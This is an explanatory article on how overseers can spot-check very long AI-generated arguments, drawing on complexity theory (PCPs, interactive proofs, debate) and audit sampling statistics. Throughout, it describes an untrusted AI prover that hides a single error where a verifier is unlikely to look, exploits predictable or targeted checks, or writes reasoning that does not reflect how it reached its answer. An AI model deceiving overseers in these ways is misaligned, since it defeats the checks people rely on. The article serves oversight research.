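# Spot-checking very long AI-generated arguments by reading only a small part of them

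## What it means to check an argument without reading all of it

Spot-checking an argument means deciding whether to accept its conclusion after reading only a small part of it, usually picked at random. Auditors check a company's accounts in a similar way. Since the 1980s, researchers in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or communication a problem requires, have worked out the conditions under which a reader can rely on such a check. AI safety researchers have taken up that theory because AI models can write documents longer than their overseers have time to read.

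Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, use the example of training a language model to draft laws or legal contracts. For this training, someone has to label each draft as good or bad. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so a label of "good" is of little use unless every passage is right, and only human judgement can settle what "right" means here. Paying an expert to read a whole contract carefully for each label is far too expensive. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use the same example and add one in which a model answers from a huge dataset, such as the web, and the overseer can look up only a few entries. In both cases the hope is for sublinear verification, meaning that the work of checking grows more slowly than the document or dataset.

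### A report of 10,000 steps

Suppose a company asks an AI model whether its supplier contracts comply with a data-protection law. The model returns a report of 10,000 steps that ends with the answer "yes". The overseer is a lawyer who has time to read about 300 of the steps. A few lines of this invented report might look like this.

| Step | Claim | Cites |
|---|---|---|
| 212 | Contract 17 lets the supplier keep customer records for 36 months | text of contract 17 |
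| 213 | The law allows 24 months unless the customer agrees to more | text of the law |
| 214 | Customers agree to 36 months when they sign up | the sign-up form |
| 2,031 | Contract 17 complies on storage time | steps 212, 213, 214 |
| 9,874 | All supplier contracts comply on storage time | step 2,031 and its counterpart for every other contract |
| 10,000 | Yes, the company complies | step 9,874 and the steps that close the other topics |

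The report can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each step to every earlier step it cites. The arrows never form a loop because no step cites a later one. Thousands of steps at the edge of the graph rest directly on documents, and the steps that build on them converge on step 10,000.

A step is the smallest unit of an argument that a reader can judge right or wrong given what it cites. A step can therefore be right even if something it cites is wrong. If the sign-up form contains no such agreement, step 214 is wrong, but steps 2,031, 9,874 and 10,000 are still right, because each follows from what it cites. The conclusion is now unsupported, but the error is visible only at step 214, and a lawyer who reads 300 steps at random has a 3% chance of finding it. The review article *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* describes the same problem in mathematics, where anyone can build a "proof"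 of a false assertion around one well-hidden error, as in the old schoolroom proofs that 1 = 2, and a reader who skims will usually miss it.

### Prover, verifier and their possible mistakes

Complexity theorists describe this situation in terms of a prover and a verifier. The prover, here the AI model, is untrusted and argues for a claim. The verifier is weaker than the prover and decides whether to accept the claim. It may be a person, a smaller model or a program. A query is one look by the verifier at one place in the argument.

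An oracle is a source of answers that the prover and verifier can consult but not inspect. Human judgement is the oracle that matters most for contracts, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues also count search results and camera observations. In their setup, the prover consults human judgement by predicting what a person would answer, using what it learned in training. When the verifier consults the oracle, an actual person has to answer, so only the verifier's queries take up a person's time.

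A verifier who reads only a part of the argument will sometimes get it wrong, and theorists bound the two possible mistakes separately:

- **Completeness** is the guarantee that the verifier accepts a true claim, honestly argued, with high probability.
- **Soundness** is the guarantee that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, however the prover behaves. The largest probability with which the verifier accepts a false claim is the **soundness error**.

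Either guarantee is easy to meet on its own. A lawyer who approves every report has perfect completeness, and one who rejects every report has perfect soundness. Neither guarantee covers a true claim with a bad argument, so the verifier may accept or reject it.

Soundness must hold "however the prover behaves", which makes it a much stronger guarantee than a good average record. It covers even a prover that knows the verifier's method and places its one error where the verifier is least likely to look. Randomness protects the verifier. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, observed that the verifier need not trust or even know the prover, so long as it can trust its own coin tosses. If the model can predict which 300 steps the lawyer will read, the guarantee no longer holds.

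Repetition quickly shrinks a soundness error of 1/2. *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* illustrates this with a wine tasting. Someone claims that an expensive wine and a cheap one taste different, and a sceptical friend tests the claim by pouring a glass from one of the bottles at random, out of sight, and asking which it was. If the wines taste different, the taster can answer correctly every time, but if they don't, the taster can do no better than guess and will be right half the time. After ten glasses, with a fresh coin toss for each, a false claim survives with probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. In general, k independent repetitions reduce a soundness error of s to sᵏ, provided that the verifier rejects if any repetition fails.

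This arithmetic assumes that the repetitions are independent. Ten readings of step 214 by the same lawyer are not, because whatever misled the lawyer the first time will probably do so again. Rejecting at the first failure can also reject many honest arguments if completeness is imperfect. An honest argument that passes each check with probability 95% passes all ten only about 60% of the time. The usual remedy is a majority vote over many runs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this works if true claims pass more than half the time and false claims less than half, with a constant gap between the two rates.

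### Three models of a verifier with little time

The theory offers three models of such a verifier, which differ in what the verifier may do.

In a *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP, the verifier reads a few randomly chosen places in a proof that the prover has written in a special format. Quanta Magazine's *How Computer Scientists Learned to Reinvent the Proof* (2022) compares this to checking a dinner bill for a million people. Normally a diner who doubts the total has to add up every line, but the bill can be reformatted so that checking a few places is enough. The PCP theorem shows that the number of places need not grow with the length of the bill. Writing the proof in this format takes the prover extra work, and the verifier reads parts of the encoded proof rather than its original lines. The whole encoded proof also has to exist before the verifier chooses where to look.

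*Property testing* does not need the special format. The verifier samples a large object as it stands and decides whether it has some property, but only has to detect large departures from that property. In *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron require a tester to accept objects that have the property and to reject, with high probability, objects that are ε-far from having it. An object is ε-far if at least a fraction ε of its places would have to change for it to have the property. The tester may accept or reject objects in between. The paper credits the first formulation of property testing to Rubinfeld and Sudan.

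One of their examples is a graph that represents a design. The design is good if its points can be split into two groups so that every link runs between the groups. The tester always accepts a good design and usually rejects one that would take a lot of changes to repair, but it may accept a bad design that needs only a few changes. The number of queries depends on ε, not on the size of the graph. With ε at 5%, a similar test could be expected to catch a compliance report in which at least 500 of the 10,000 steps would have to change. The missing consent in step 214 is far below that threshold, so the test may miss it.

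In an *interactive proof*, such as the wine test, the verifier questions the prover, and a later question can depend on an earlier answer. Goldwasser and colleagues contrasted proofs that can be "written down in a book" with proofs that can be "explained in class", where listeners may interrupt at the crucial points and the lecturer need not answer every conceivable question in advance. Interaction lets a fast verifier check any claim that a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, even if the computation would take exponentially long (a result written as IP = PSPACE). But a prover that hears the questions before answering can adapt its answers to them.

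### From cryptography to AI oversight

Goldwasser and colleagues wrote their 1985 paper on a question from cryptography: how much does a proof give away beyond the truth of its conclusion? O'Donnell writes in *A history of the PCP Theorem* that conferences had reportedly rejected the paper three times. László Babai published a closely related idea at the conference where the paper appeared.

A few years later, Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) explicitly addressed very long arguments in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*. They started from mathematical proofs too large for one person to check, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which then filled an estimated 15,000 pages. They showed how to transform any fully formal proof into a "transparent" one, which a verifier can check in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the proof's length. Logarithms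 grow very slowly; they noted that the logarithm of the number of particles in the visible universe is under 300. They imagined one small, reliable computer monitoring many supercomputers that run powerful but possibly unreliable software. People now describe the oversight of AI in similar terms. The PCP theorem followed in 1992.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applies these ideas to training AI systems, with two models arguing against each other before a human judge. It suggests that if the answer to a question is a 100-page summary, the models can show the judge small parts of it as the dispute requires. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that a judge has to inspect to decide such a debate correctly.

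The older theorems do not transfer directly to contracts because they apply to claims with an exact mathematical definition, and whether a customer "agreed" to something has none. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that both the PCP theorem and IP = PSPACE become false once a computation may consult an arbitrary oracle, such as human judgement. Theorists call a result relativising if it still holds when all parties can consult any oracle, and few of the famous results about proofs are relativising. Chen and colleagues explain, roughly, that if the conclusion depends on every one of the oracle's answers and the answers follow no pattern, the verifier must check them all. Their results for a single prover therefore need an extra assumption, either that a small fraction of wrong answers would leave the conclusion unchanged or that the oracle has a strong algebraic structure.

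### The argument on the page and the process behind it

In each of these models, the verifier judges what the prover presents and ignores how the prover arrived at it. This is mostly an advantage, because soundness holds against every possible prover, so the verifier needs no theory of what goes on inside the AI. People also accept arguments from writers who reached their conclusion first and found reasons for it later, which is fine if the reasons are good.

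A lawyer who checks a language model's written argument may not learn how the model reached its answer. Models often write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps that leads to an answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, collects evidence that these steps may not reflect how the model reached the answer. For example, models change their answer when someone reorders the options of a multiple-choice question, then write a plausible rationale that doesn't mention the reordering. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites similar findings that models use hints without mentioning them and keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a simple statistical probe of a model's internal activity could identify the final answer before the model had written any reasoning.

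A model's answer can still depend on its written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports tests of whether 16 models' answers depended on the individual steps they wrote. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary to the answer. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained to reason through reinforcement learning, the figure was 74–88% on five of six tasks but only 24% on the sixth, a set of medical questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also mentions evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A model might well need its reasoning for a 10,000-step compliance review, but the lawyer cannot tell from the text whether it did.

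Suppose the model chose "yes" because the wording of the request hinted that the company wanted that answer, and wrote the 10,000 steps afterwards. If the steps are right, the company complies with the law, and the lawyer can rely on the report despite its origin. But the lawyer still doesn't know what the model will do next month if the request contains the same hint and the contracts break the law. To find out, someone would have to vary the hint and compare the answers, or examine the model's internal activity, because reading more of the report would not help.

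## Deciding how many steps to read and when to accept

The lawyer can read about 300 of the report's 10,000 steps. Even if all 300 are right, the lawyer won't know how many of the other 9,700 are wrong. Statisticians handle this by choosing a level of error that would be unacceptable and calculating how often a random sample from a report with that many errors would contain none.

Suppose a fraction ε of the steps are wrong. A step picked at random is right with probability 1 − ε, and k independent picks are all right with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one wrong step is therefore

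1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

If the lawyer will tolerate a chance δ of missing every wrong step, k has to be large enough that (1 − ε)ᵏ ≤ δ. For small ε, the left side is close to exp(−εk), which gives the rule

k ≈ ln(1/δ) / ε.

With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, the rule gives 300 and the exact formula 299.

| Wrong steps out of 10,000 | Chance that 299 random checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
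| 500 | over 99.99% | 59 |
| 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

The last two rows assume that the lawyer never picks the same step twice, which saves work once the sample is a large part of the report.

Other professions use the same arithmetic. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard for sampling in company audits, gives an example in which an auditor can tolerate deviations in 5% of items and finds none in a sample of 60. The auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. By the formula, the chance of finding no deviations if the true rate were above 5% is 4.6% or less. Plant-health inspectors commonly sample 600 pieces of fruit from a consignment. According to *Inferring fruit infestation prevalence* (2026), that is enough to detect an infestation rate of 0.5% with 95% confidence if inspectors miss no infested fruit in the sample.

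The length of the report doesn't appear in the formula. According to the US standard, the number of items likewise has "virtually no effect" on sample size unless there are very few items. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, conclude that checking has to grow roughly in proportion to a document's length. The two results are compatible because auditors fix the fraction of wrong items, while Bańka and Chudziak fix their number, f. With f fixed, ε is f/n in a document of n steps, and the rule becomes k ≈ (n/f) ln(1/δ).

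An auditor can accept a small fraction of errors because accounts can contain small misstatements without being misleading. In the compliance report, even one error may be too many, since the missing consent in step 214 is enough to leave the "yes" unsupported. A sample of 299 steps is adequate only if the conclusion would still hold with a few wrong steps, and the lawyer has to establish that separately.

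### What a clean sample is worth

The chance of catching a bad report is not yet the chance that a report is good once it has passed. Bańka and Chudziak calculate the second figure with Bayes' rule. If p is the probability, before any checking, that the report is free of errors, and q is the probability that a faulty report passes, then

P(no errors | pass) = p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Suppose the lawyer starts out 50% confident that the report is sound, then spends several days reading 299 steps and finds nothing wrong. The lawyer's confidence rises to 95% if a faulty report would contain 100 wrong steps, but only to 50.8% if it would contain one.

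Adding correct but irrelevant text makes a faulty document more likely to pass. A document with two false claims passes five checks 22% of the time if it has 10 claims in total, and 88% of the time if it has 80. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these figures on documents assembled from a fact-checking dataset, though their simulated checker always used the correct labels, so the experiment mainly tests the arithmetic. As the documents grew, the overall pass rate rose from 61% to 94%, so a company that watched only this rate would think its AI was improving. But the probability that a passing document was sound fell from 82% to 53%.

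How confident the lawyer needs to be depends on the stakes. If approving a sound report gains V and approving a faulty one loses L, approval is worthwhile only when the probability that the report is sound is at least L/(V + L). If L is nine times V, that threshold is 90%. If the lawyer starts at 50% and a faulty report would contain two false claims, reaching 90% takes 7 checks that find no errors in a report of 10 claims, and 53 in a report of 80.

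### When the reader makes mistakes

All these figures assume a reader who recognises every wrong step and never objects to a right one. Suppose instead that the lawyer recognises a wrong step with probability s, called the sensitivity. A random check now exposes an error with probability sε, and the sample has to grow to

k ≈ ln(1/δ) / (sε).

At 50% sensitivity, meaning that a checker catches half of the flawed steps it reads, 598 checks are needed instead of 299. Veterinary authorities routinely make this correction. *Assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2017*, which covers European monitoring for a fox tapeworm, gives the sensitivity of Ireland's test as 78%. Ireland therefore needed 383 samples rather than 299 to detect infection in 1% of foxes with 95% confidence, and it collected 405.

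A larger sample compensates for missed errors only if there are plenty of errors to find. If step 214 is the only wrong step, a lawyer with 50% sensitivity who reads all 10,000 steps still misses it half the time. The PCAOB uses the term "nonsampling risk" for this problem, since an auditor who fails to recognise a misstatement would miss it even after examining every item. A prover can also choose which kind of mistake to make, so s should be the lawyer's sensitivity to the kind that is hardest to spot, which may be far below the average.

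False alarms are a bigger problem for honest reports. If the lawyer wrongly objects to 2% of correct steps, 299 checks of a perfect report raise about six alarms. The chance of raising none is 0.98²⁹⁹, or 0.24%, so a lawyer who rejects at the first alarm will reject nearly every perfect report.

Factories deal with this by allowing a few defects. *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, part of a handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, describes plans in which an inspector tests n items and rejects the batch if more than c are defective. If the lawyer read 299 steps and accepted up to 10 alarms, about 96% of perfect reports would pass. But so would about 87% of reports with 100 wrong steps, because at 50% sensitivity they would produce only 7.4 alarms on average. To separate the two kinds of report with a 5% risk of error each way, the lawyer would need roughly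 10,000 checks, as many as the report has steps.

The reason is visible in a correction that Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, apply to AI models that grade other models' answers. Put in terms of alarms, if a reader objects to a fraction r of the steps and has a false-alarm rate of a, the estimated fraction of wrong steps is

ε = (r − a) / (s − a).

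When wrong steps are rare, r is barely larger than a, and chance variation in the number of alarms can easily hide the difference. A wrong estimate of a does as much harm. Planners of public-health surveys have this problem when they decide whether a region is free of a disease. In *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a survey that tests 500 people for tapeworm must find fewer than 15 positives to pass. If the test gives fewer false positives than the planners think, the limit is too high and they may declare an infected region clean. Similarly, a lawyer who objects to 1% of correct steps and catches every wrong one would raise about six alarms in a report with 100 wrong steps. Someone who believed the false-alarm rate was 2% would expect the same number from a report with no wrong steps.

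Re-checking the alarms works much better than counting them. If a second, independent reader also objects to 2% of correct steps, both readers object to the same correct step only 0.04% of the time, and 89% of perfect reports pass 299 checks. But a real error now counts only if both readers catch it. If each catches 50% of wrong steps, together they confirm only a quarter of the wrong steps in the sample, and the sample has to grow to 1,197 steps.

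The second reader sees only the alarms, so they can spend hours on each. Suppose this careful reading confirms 95% of real errors and wrongly confirms one correct step in 1,000. Then 630 first readings are enough to catch a report with 1% wrong steps 95% of the time. In a perfect report, those readings raise about 13 alarms, and about 99% of perfect reports pass. These figures hold only if the two readers err independently. If both learned the same mistaken reading of the law, for example, the second will confirm the first's false alarms.

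### Choosing steps when the author can choose where to err

Industrial sampling plans rely partly on defects occurring at random. BSI's *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, for example, assumes that defects "occur randomly and with statistical independence". A prover can put its error in any step, so the lawyer has to choose steps at random.

A uniform random sample is the best defence against a single hidden error. If the lawyer reads k of n steps, the steps' chances of being read add up to k, so at least one step has a chance of k/n or less. A uniform sample gives every step a chance of exactly k/n, so the prover can't make the error less likely to be read by choosing where to put it.

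The US audit standard also accepts "haphazard" selection as a way to get a representative sample. That may be reasonable for catching a bookkeeper's accidental errors, but not for checking a model that has learned which passages lawyers tend to skip.

Random picks are also scattered across the report, which is inconvenient because the lawyer needs contract 17 open to judge step 212. Picking 30 contracts at random and reading 10 steps on each would be quicker, but steps about the same contract tend to be right or wrong together. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives the standard correction for the same problem in animals that live in herds. The sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number sampled per group and ρ measures how alike the members of a group are. With b = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 300 clustered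 steps give about as much information as 107 independent ones.

#### Reading the important steps more often

Auditors often choose not to sample uniformly. In monetary unit sampling, an item's chance of selection is proportional to its value. Under the US standard, auditors should examine individually any item on which they cannot accept sampling risk, such as one large enough to distort the accounts by itself. *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008) discusses making a precinct's chance of an audit depend on how much an error there could change the result.

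The lawyer could give each step a weight and pick steps with probability proportional to it. If the wrong steps together carry at least a fraction θ of the total weight, each pick finds one with probability at least θ, and the sample size becomes ln(1/δ)/θ. Three wrong steps that together carry 1% of the weight are then as easy to find as 100 wrong steps in a uniform sample.

This helps if errors in light steps cannot overturn the conclusion. Election auditors can make sure of that because the number of registered voters limits how many votes a precinct can have miscounted. Arguments rarely have such a limit. Only step 2,031 cites step 214, so weighting steps by number of citations would make step 214 one of the lightest in the report. Yet the conclusion requires every contract to comply, so an error about contract 17 would overturn it just as an error about the law would. If the lawyer uses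 half of 299 picks on the 200 most-cited steps, the chance of reading any one of those rises from 3% to 53%, but the chance for each of the other 9,800 falls to 1.5%. The prover also writes the citations, so it can make a crucial step look unimportant.

A reader's suspicions can help find errors that nobody has tried to hide. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), experimenters planted defects in AI-written drafts. An AI reviewer that could look up only one line of a draft picked the defective line 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random lookup. A prover trying to deceive this reviewer would learn what kinds of lines it tends to check and put the error elsewhere.

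The model's own confidence can also guide the sample, even if it is badly calibrated. Choi and colleagues group a model's answers by stated confidence, check a random sample from each group and weight the results by group size. They tested the method on GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, 80.5% of which were correct. With 200 answers checked, the estimate was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when checks were allocated in proportion to group size, and by 4.6 points when every group got the same number. Proportional allocation also helps against a dishonest prover, because every step keeps about the same chance of selection and the prover gains nothing by claiming to be sure of its wrong step. The method estimates the overall error rate, but it is no better than a uniform sample at finding a single error.

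### Building up evidence in a conversation

So far, the lawyer has fixed the sample size in advance. A lawyer who can question the model may prefer to follow up on suspicious answers and stop once satisfied. This can invalidate an ordinary statistical test, because the lawyer could stop when the results happen to look good. Sequential plans avoid this problem by fixing the stopping rule beforehand. According to ISO (2006), they also require the smallest average sample size among plans with similar statistical properties.

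Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, design a sequential rule for a person questioning an AI model. It needs two numbers for each check. The first, q, is an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly. The second, c, is a lower limit on the probability that the person does so. In the worst case, a botched check always passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

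q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person keeps a running evidence value M, which starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies M by 1/q̄, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts the claim when M reaches 1/δ, a threshold fixed in advance, and rejects it if the allotted rounds run out first. Questions that only ask for clarification use up a round but leave M unchanged.

The first theorem is about soundness. For any false claim, however the model adapts its answers,

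Pr(M ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ.

The proof treats M as a gambler's money. If the claim is false, it passes each round with probability at most q̄. M is multiplied by 1/q̄ when the claim passes and falls to zero when it fails, so on average M never increases. A gambler who starts with 1 and never has an advantage reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, however they bet and whenever they quit. The guarantee therefore holds with adaptive questions and early stopping, and the rounds need not be independent.

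The second theorem is about completeness. Suppose the claim is true, the model is honest and gives an adequate answer in round m with probability at least aₘ, and K passed checks are enough to reach the threshold. Then

Pr(accept) ≥ a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K.

No factor exceeds 1, so an extra round can lower this guarantee but never raise it. If every answer is perfect and the person carries out 98% of checks correctly, the guarantee after 299 rounds is 0.24%, the same as for the lawyer who rejects at the first false alarm. The soundness target therefore sets a minimum number of rounds and the completeness target sets a maximum, and sometimes no number of rounds meets both.

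#### A schedule with 100 requirements

Zhang and colleagues apply the rule to a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists J requirements, such as "the keynote speaker is not also on a panel at that time", and each round checks one at random against the original records. A schedule with a conflict violates at least one requirement, so each check exposes it with probability at least 1/J and misses it with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J.

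With J = 100, δ = 5% and an organiser who makes no mistakes, accepting a schedule requires 299 passed checks, by the same calculation as for a report with 1% wrong steps. An organiser who carries out checks correctly 90% of the time needs 332, and a correct schedule would almost certainly fail at least one of them. Because the organiser draws from the full list each time, those 332 checks average more than three per requirement. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an organiser who made no mistakes could instead check each of the 100 requirements once and know whether the schedule was correct. For a single wrong step among 10,000, the same rule would require about 30,000 passed checks.

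Following up on suspicious answers takes still more checks. The organiser may mix random checks with targeted questions, provided that the probability of a random check is fixed before the round and the model can't tell which kind it is facing. But only the random checks count towards the theorem's guarantee, because a dishonest model might steer the targeted questions away from the conflict. If one round in five is random on average, the organiser who is 90% reliable needs 1,663 passed checks. The targeted questions may still find the conflict much sooner.

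The organiser also has to write the list of requirements independently of the model's answers. PCAOB similarly notes that an auditor cannot find items omitted from accounts by sampling the recorded ones. If the compliance report leaves out contract 41, all 10,000 of its steps could be right and no sample of them would reveal the gap. The lawyer would have to draw contracts from the company's own files and look for each in the report.

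### Several small checks or one large one

A single thorough check exposes any error if the reader does it perfectly, but the reader may lose track halfway. Small checks are easier to carry out, though each is less likely to expose an error. Zhang and colleagues compare the two on the product of two 20 × 20 matrices, which a model claims to have calculated correctly. They aim for at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong product and at most a 10% chance of rejecting a right one.

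The large check is to multiply the matrices again. Done correctly, it would expose every error, but a person is assumed to do it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so the chance of accepting a wrong product could be as high as 6.2%. The small check, devised by Freivalds in 1977, multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. It exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Five such checks, each carried out correctly about 99% of the time, lower the false-acceptance bound to 3.3%, while a right product passes with probability at least 91.1%. Four checks would be too few to meet the target for false acceptance, and six would be too many to meet the target for passing a right product.

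In general, a review of n small checks meets both targets if each is carried out correctly with probability at least

max{ (1 − δ^(1/n)) / (1 − q), (1 − γ)^(1/n) / a },

where γ is the tolerated chance of rejecting a true claim and a is the model's reliability in answering. In the matrix example, this comes to 98.9%, compared with 95% for the single large check. Splitting up the work therefore pays only if it makes each piece so much easier that people do it more reliably, even though each piece gets a fifth of the effort.

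It is an open question whether people manage this, because the reliability figures are assumptions. If the large check were half as demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, it would meet both targets too. They also warn that a success rate averaged over people and tasks is not enough, since a dishonest model can give accurate answers in a form that makes the check harder. By contrast, the figure of one half for Freivalds' check follows from algebra. Checking one random step of the compliance report offers no comparable guarantee, because if only one step is wrong, the check finds it with probability 1/10,000.

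## Finding out whether the conclusion survives a few wrong steps

Finding no errors in a sample of 299 steps supports the report's "yes" only if a false "yes" would have required at least about 100 wrong steps. So before relying on the sample, the lawyer has to find out how many wrong steps the conclusion can survive.

### Majorities and chains

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if, on any input, its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. In an argument, the oracle's answers are the judgements it rests on, such as whether ticking a box counts as consent. An argument is fragile if a single wrong step can overturn its conclusion.

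By definition, if a 1%-robust argument has a false conclusion, more than 1% of its judgements must be wrong. A random sample of 299 judgements will then include a wrong one at least 95% of the time, wherever the prover put the errors.

Suppose a model judges 1,000 customer complaints separately and reports that most are justified. If it counts 600 as justified when the true number is 500 or fewer, it has misjudged at least 100, and 29 random checks are enough to find at least one of them with 95% probability. Now suppose the model presents a chain of 1,000 deductions, each relying on the one before. One wrong deduction can lead to a false conclusion, and the reader has to check 950 deductions to have a 95% chance of finding it.

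A majority is robust only if the vote isn't close.

| What the model reports | Fewest wrong judgements if the conclusion is false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 complaints are justified, so most are | 100 | 29 |
| 510 of 1,000 are justified, so most are | 10 | 258 |
| 501 of 1,000 are justified, so most are | 1 | 950 |
| A chain of 1,000 deductions | 1 | 950 |

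The reader can see the reported margin before choosing a sample size, and can refuse to accept a majority on the basis of a sample if the margin is too small.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption when the oracle is human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could change is "not very meaningful". This is a good reason to want robust arguments, but many legal arguments are fragile, including the compliance report and their own example of a contract in which every passage must be right.

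### Judgements that depend on earlier ones

The complaints can be judged in any order, but the questions in a legal analysis often depend on earlier answers. Suppose the model first decides which country's law governs the contracts, and gets it wrong. It then answers 9,999 questions about that country's law, all correctly. Only one judgement is wrong, but almost every line differs from what an honest and competent author would have written. A lawyer who checks random steps against what those steps cite will probably miss the error.

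The right thing to count is therefore a report's incorrect answers, not its differences from the honest report. In *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) consider all "purported executions", which are runs that follow the computation's rules but may use incorrect oracle answers. A computation is ε-robust on an input if the right output is "accept", or if every run that wrongly accepts uses incorrect answers in at least a fraction ε of its queries. Each answer is judged against the question actually asked in that run, so the report about the wrong country's law has one error in 10,000.

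The definition covers only errors in the oracle's answers, on the assumption that the run combines them correctly. For the complaints, a program can do the counting. In a legal report, the steps that combine other steps are also judgements, and a mistake in step 10,000 alone could produce a false "yes", so the lawyer should read the last few steps in full.

A robust conclusion can also rest on fragile findings. Goldwasser and Kalai point out that a computation's final output can be robust even if some of its intermediate states are not. A sample may support the claim that most complaints are justified, but it gives little evidence about any one complaint, so the company shouldn't pay a particular customer on the basis of that sample.

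Robustness does not remove the need for unpredictable checks either. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that a short public checking procedure that makes no random choices cannot be sound with far fewer than Q queries, even for a simple majority of Q answers.

### Why no general method works for fragile arguments

A verifier cannot always check a fragile argument by replacing sampling with a cleverer method, such as having the prover write the argument in a special format or answer questions about it. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no method works for every computation that consults an oracle. For any reasonable time limit t, there are computations of about t steps that a verifier cannot reliably check with a number of oracle queries that grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the argument is long and the verifier has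 plenty of time for everything except oracle queries.

The proof uses an oracle whose answers are set in advance by independent coin tosses, and a computation whose result can change if any single answer changes. In a simplified version, the oracle answers t yes-or-no questions, and the prover claims that the number of "yes" answers is odd. The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Start with a case in which the claim is true and the prover is honest, so the verifier usually accepts.
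2. Pick one of the t questions at random and imagine a second world in which only the answer to that question is different. The number of "yes" answers is now even, so the claim is false.
3. In the second world, a cheating prover follows the honest prover's method but uses the old answer to that one question. It produces exactly the same argument as the honest prover did.
4. The verifier can tell the two worlds apart only by asking the oracle that question. With k queries, it does so with probability at most k/t.

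A verifier that accepts the honest argument with probability c therefore accepts the false claim with probability at least c − k/t. With t = 10,000 questions and k = 300 queries, a verifier that always accepts honest arguments accepts the false claim with probability at least 97%.

Interaction doesn't help, because the cheating prover also gives the same replies as the honest one. Earlier research had ruled out probabilistically checkable proofs for such computations, but those have to withstand provers with unlimited computing power. This proof also rules out arguments that only have to withstand provers with limited time, as many cryptographic ones do, because the cheating prover does little more work than the honest one, making at most t extra queries.

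Human judgements are more predictable than coin tosses. If a lawyer has accepted 50 nearly identical consent forms, the answer for the next one is fairly predictable, and a verifier might be able to exploit such patterns. The theorem shows that any spot-checking method needs some assumption about the argument, the oracle or the prover's situation, but it leaves open whether a compliance report can be spot-checked under such an assumption.

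In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) list the assumptions researchers have used to get around the theorem. One is that the computation is robust, and another is that a second, honest AI argues against the first. Their own protocol assumes instead that the oracle digitally signs each answer. Anyone can then confirm that an answer came from the oracle without asking it again, and a prover cannot forge a signature for an answer the oracle never gave. Goldwasser and Kalai show that, with signed answers, a verifier can check even a fragile computation without querying the oracle.

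Signatures would suit the parts of the report that quote documents. If the company's archive signed every extract, the model couldn't misquote contract 17, though it could still misinterpret it. Signatures are less useful for human judgement, because a person would have to answer every question and sign each answer, and the model was predicting those answers to avoid that work. A signature also shows only where an answer came from, so a signed answer can still be wrong.

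### Errors in the longest proof in mathematics

People relied on some long mathematical proofs for decades before a computer checked every step. The longest is the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. It fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced that its staff, directing dozens of AI agents, had rewritten the proof in 24 days as 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

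The work exposed many errors in the published proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but that the team had to resolve 34 "noteworthy deviations", about one for every 440 pages. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) explains that the theorem's 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. That proof was wrong, but the theorem and the classification are true.

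*AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon on a new theorem to repair the error, building on theory Solomon developed in 1976. The error had survived for 40 years in a proof that specialists relied on. A reader who picked 300 of the 15,000 pages at random would have had a 2% chance of picking the page with the error, and would still have had to notice that the assertion there was false.

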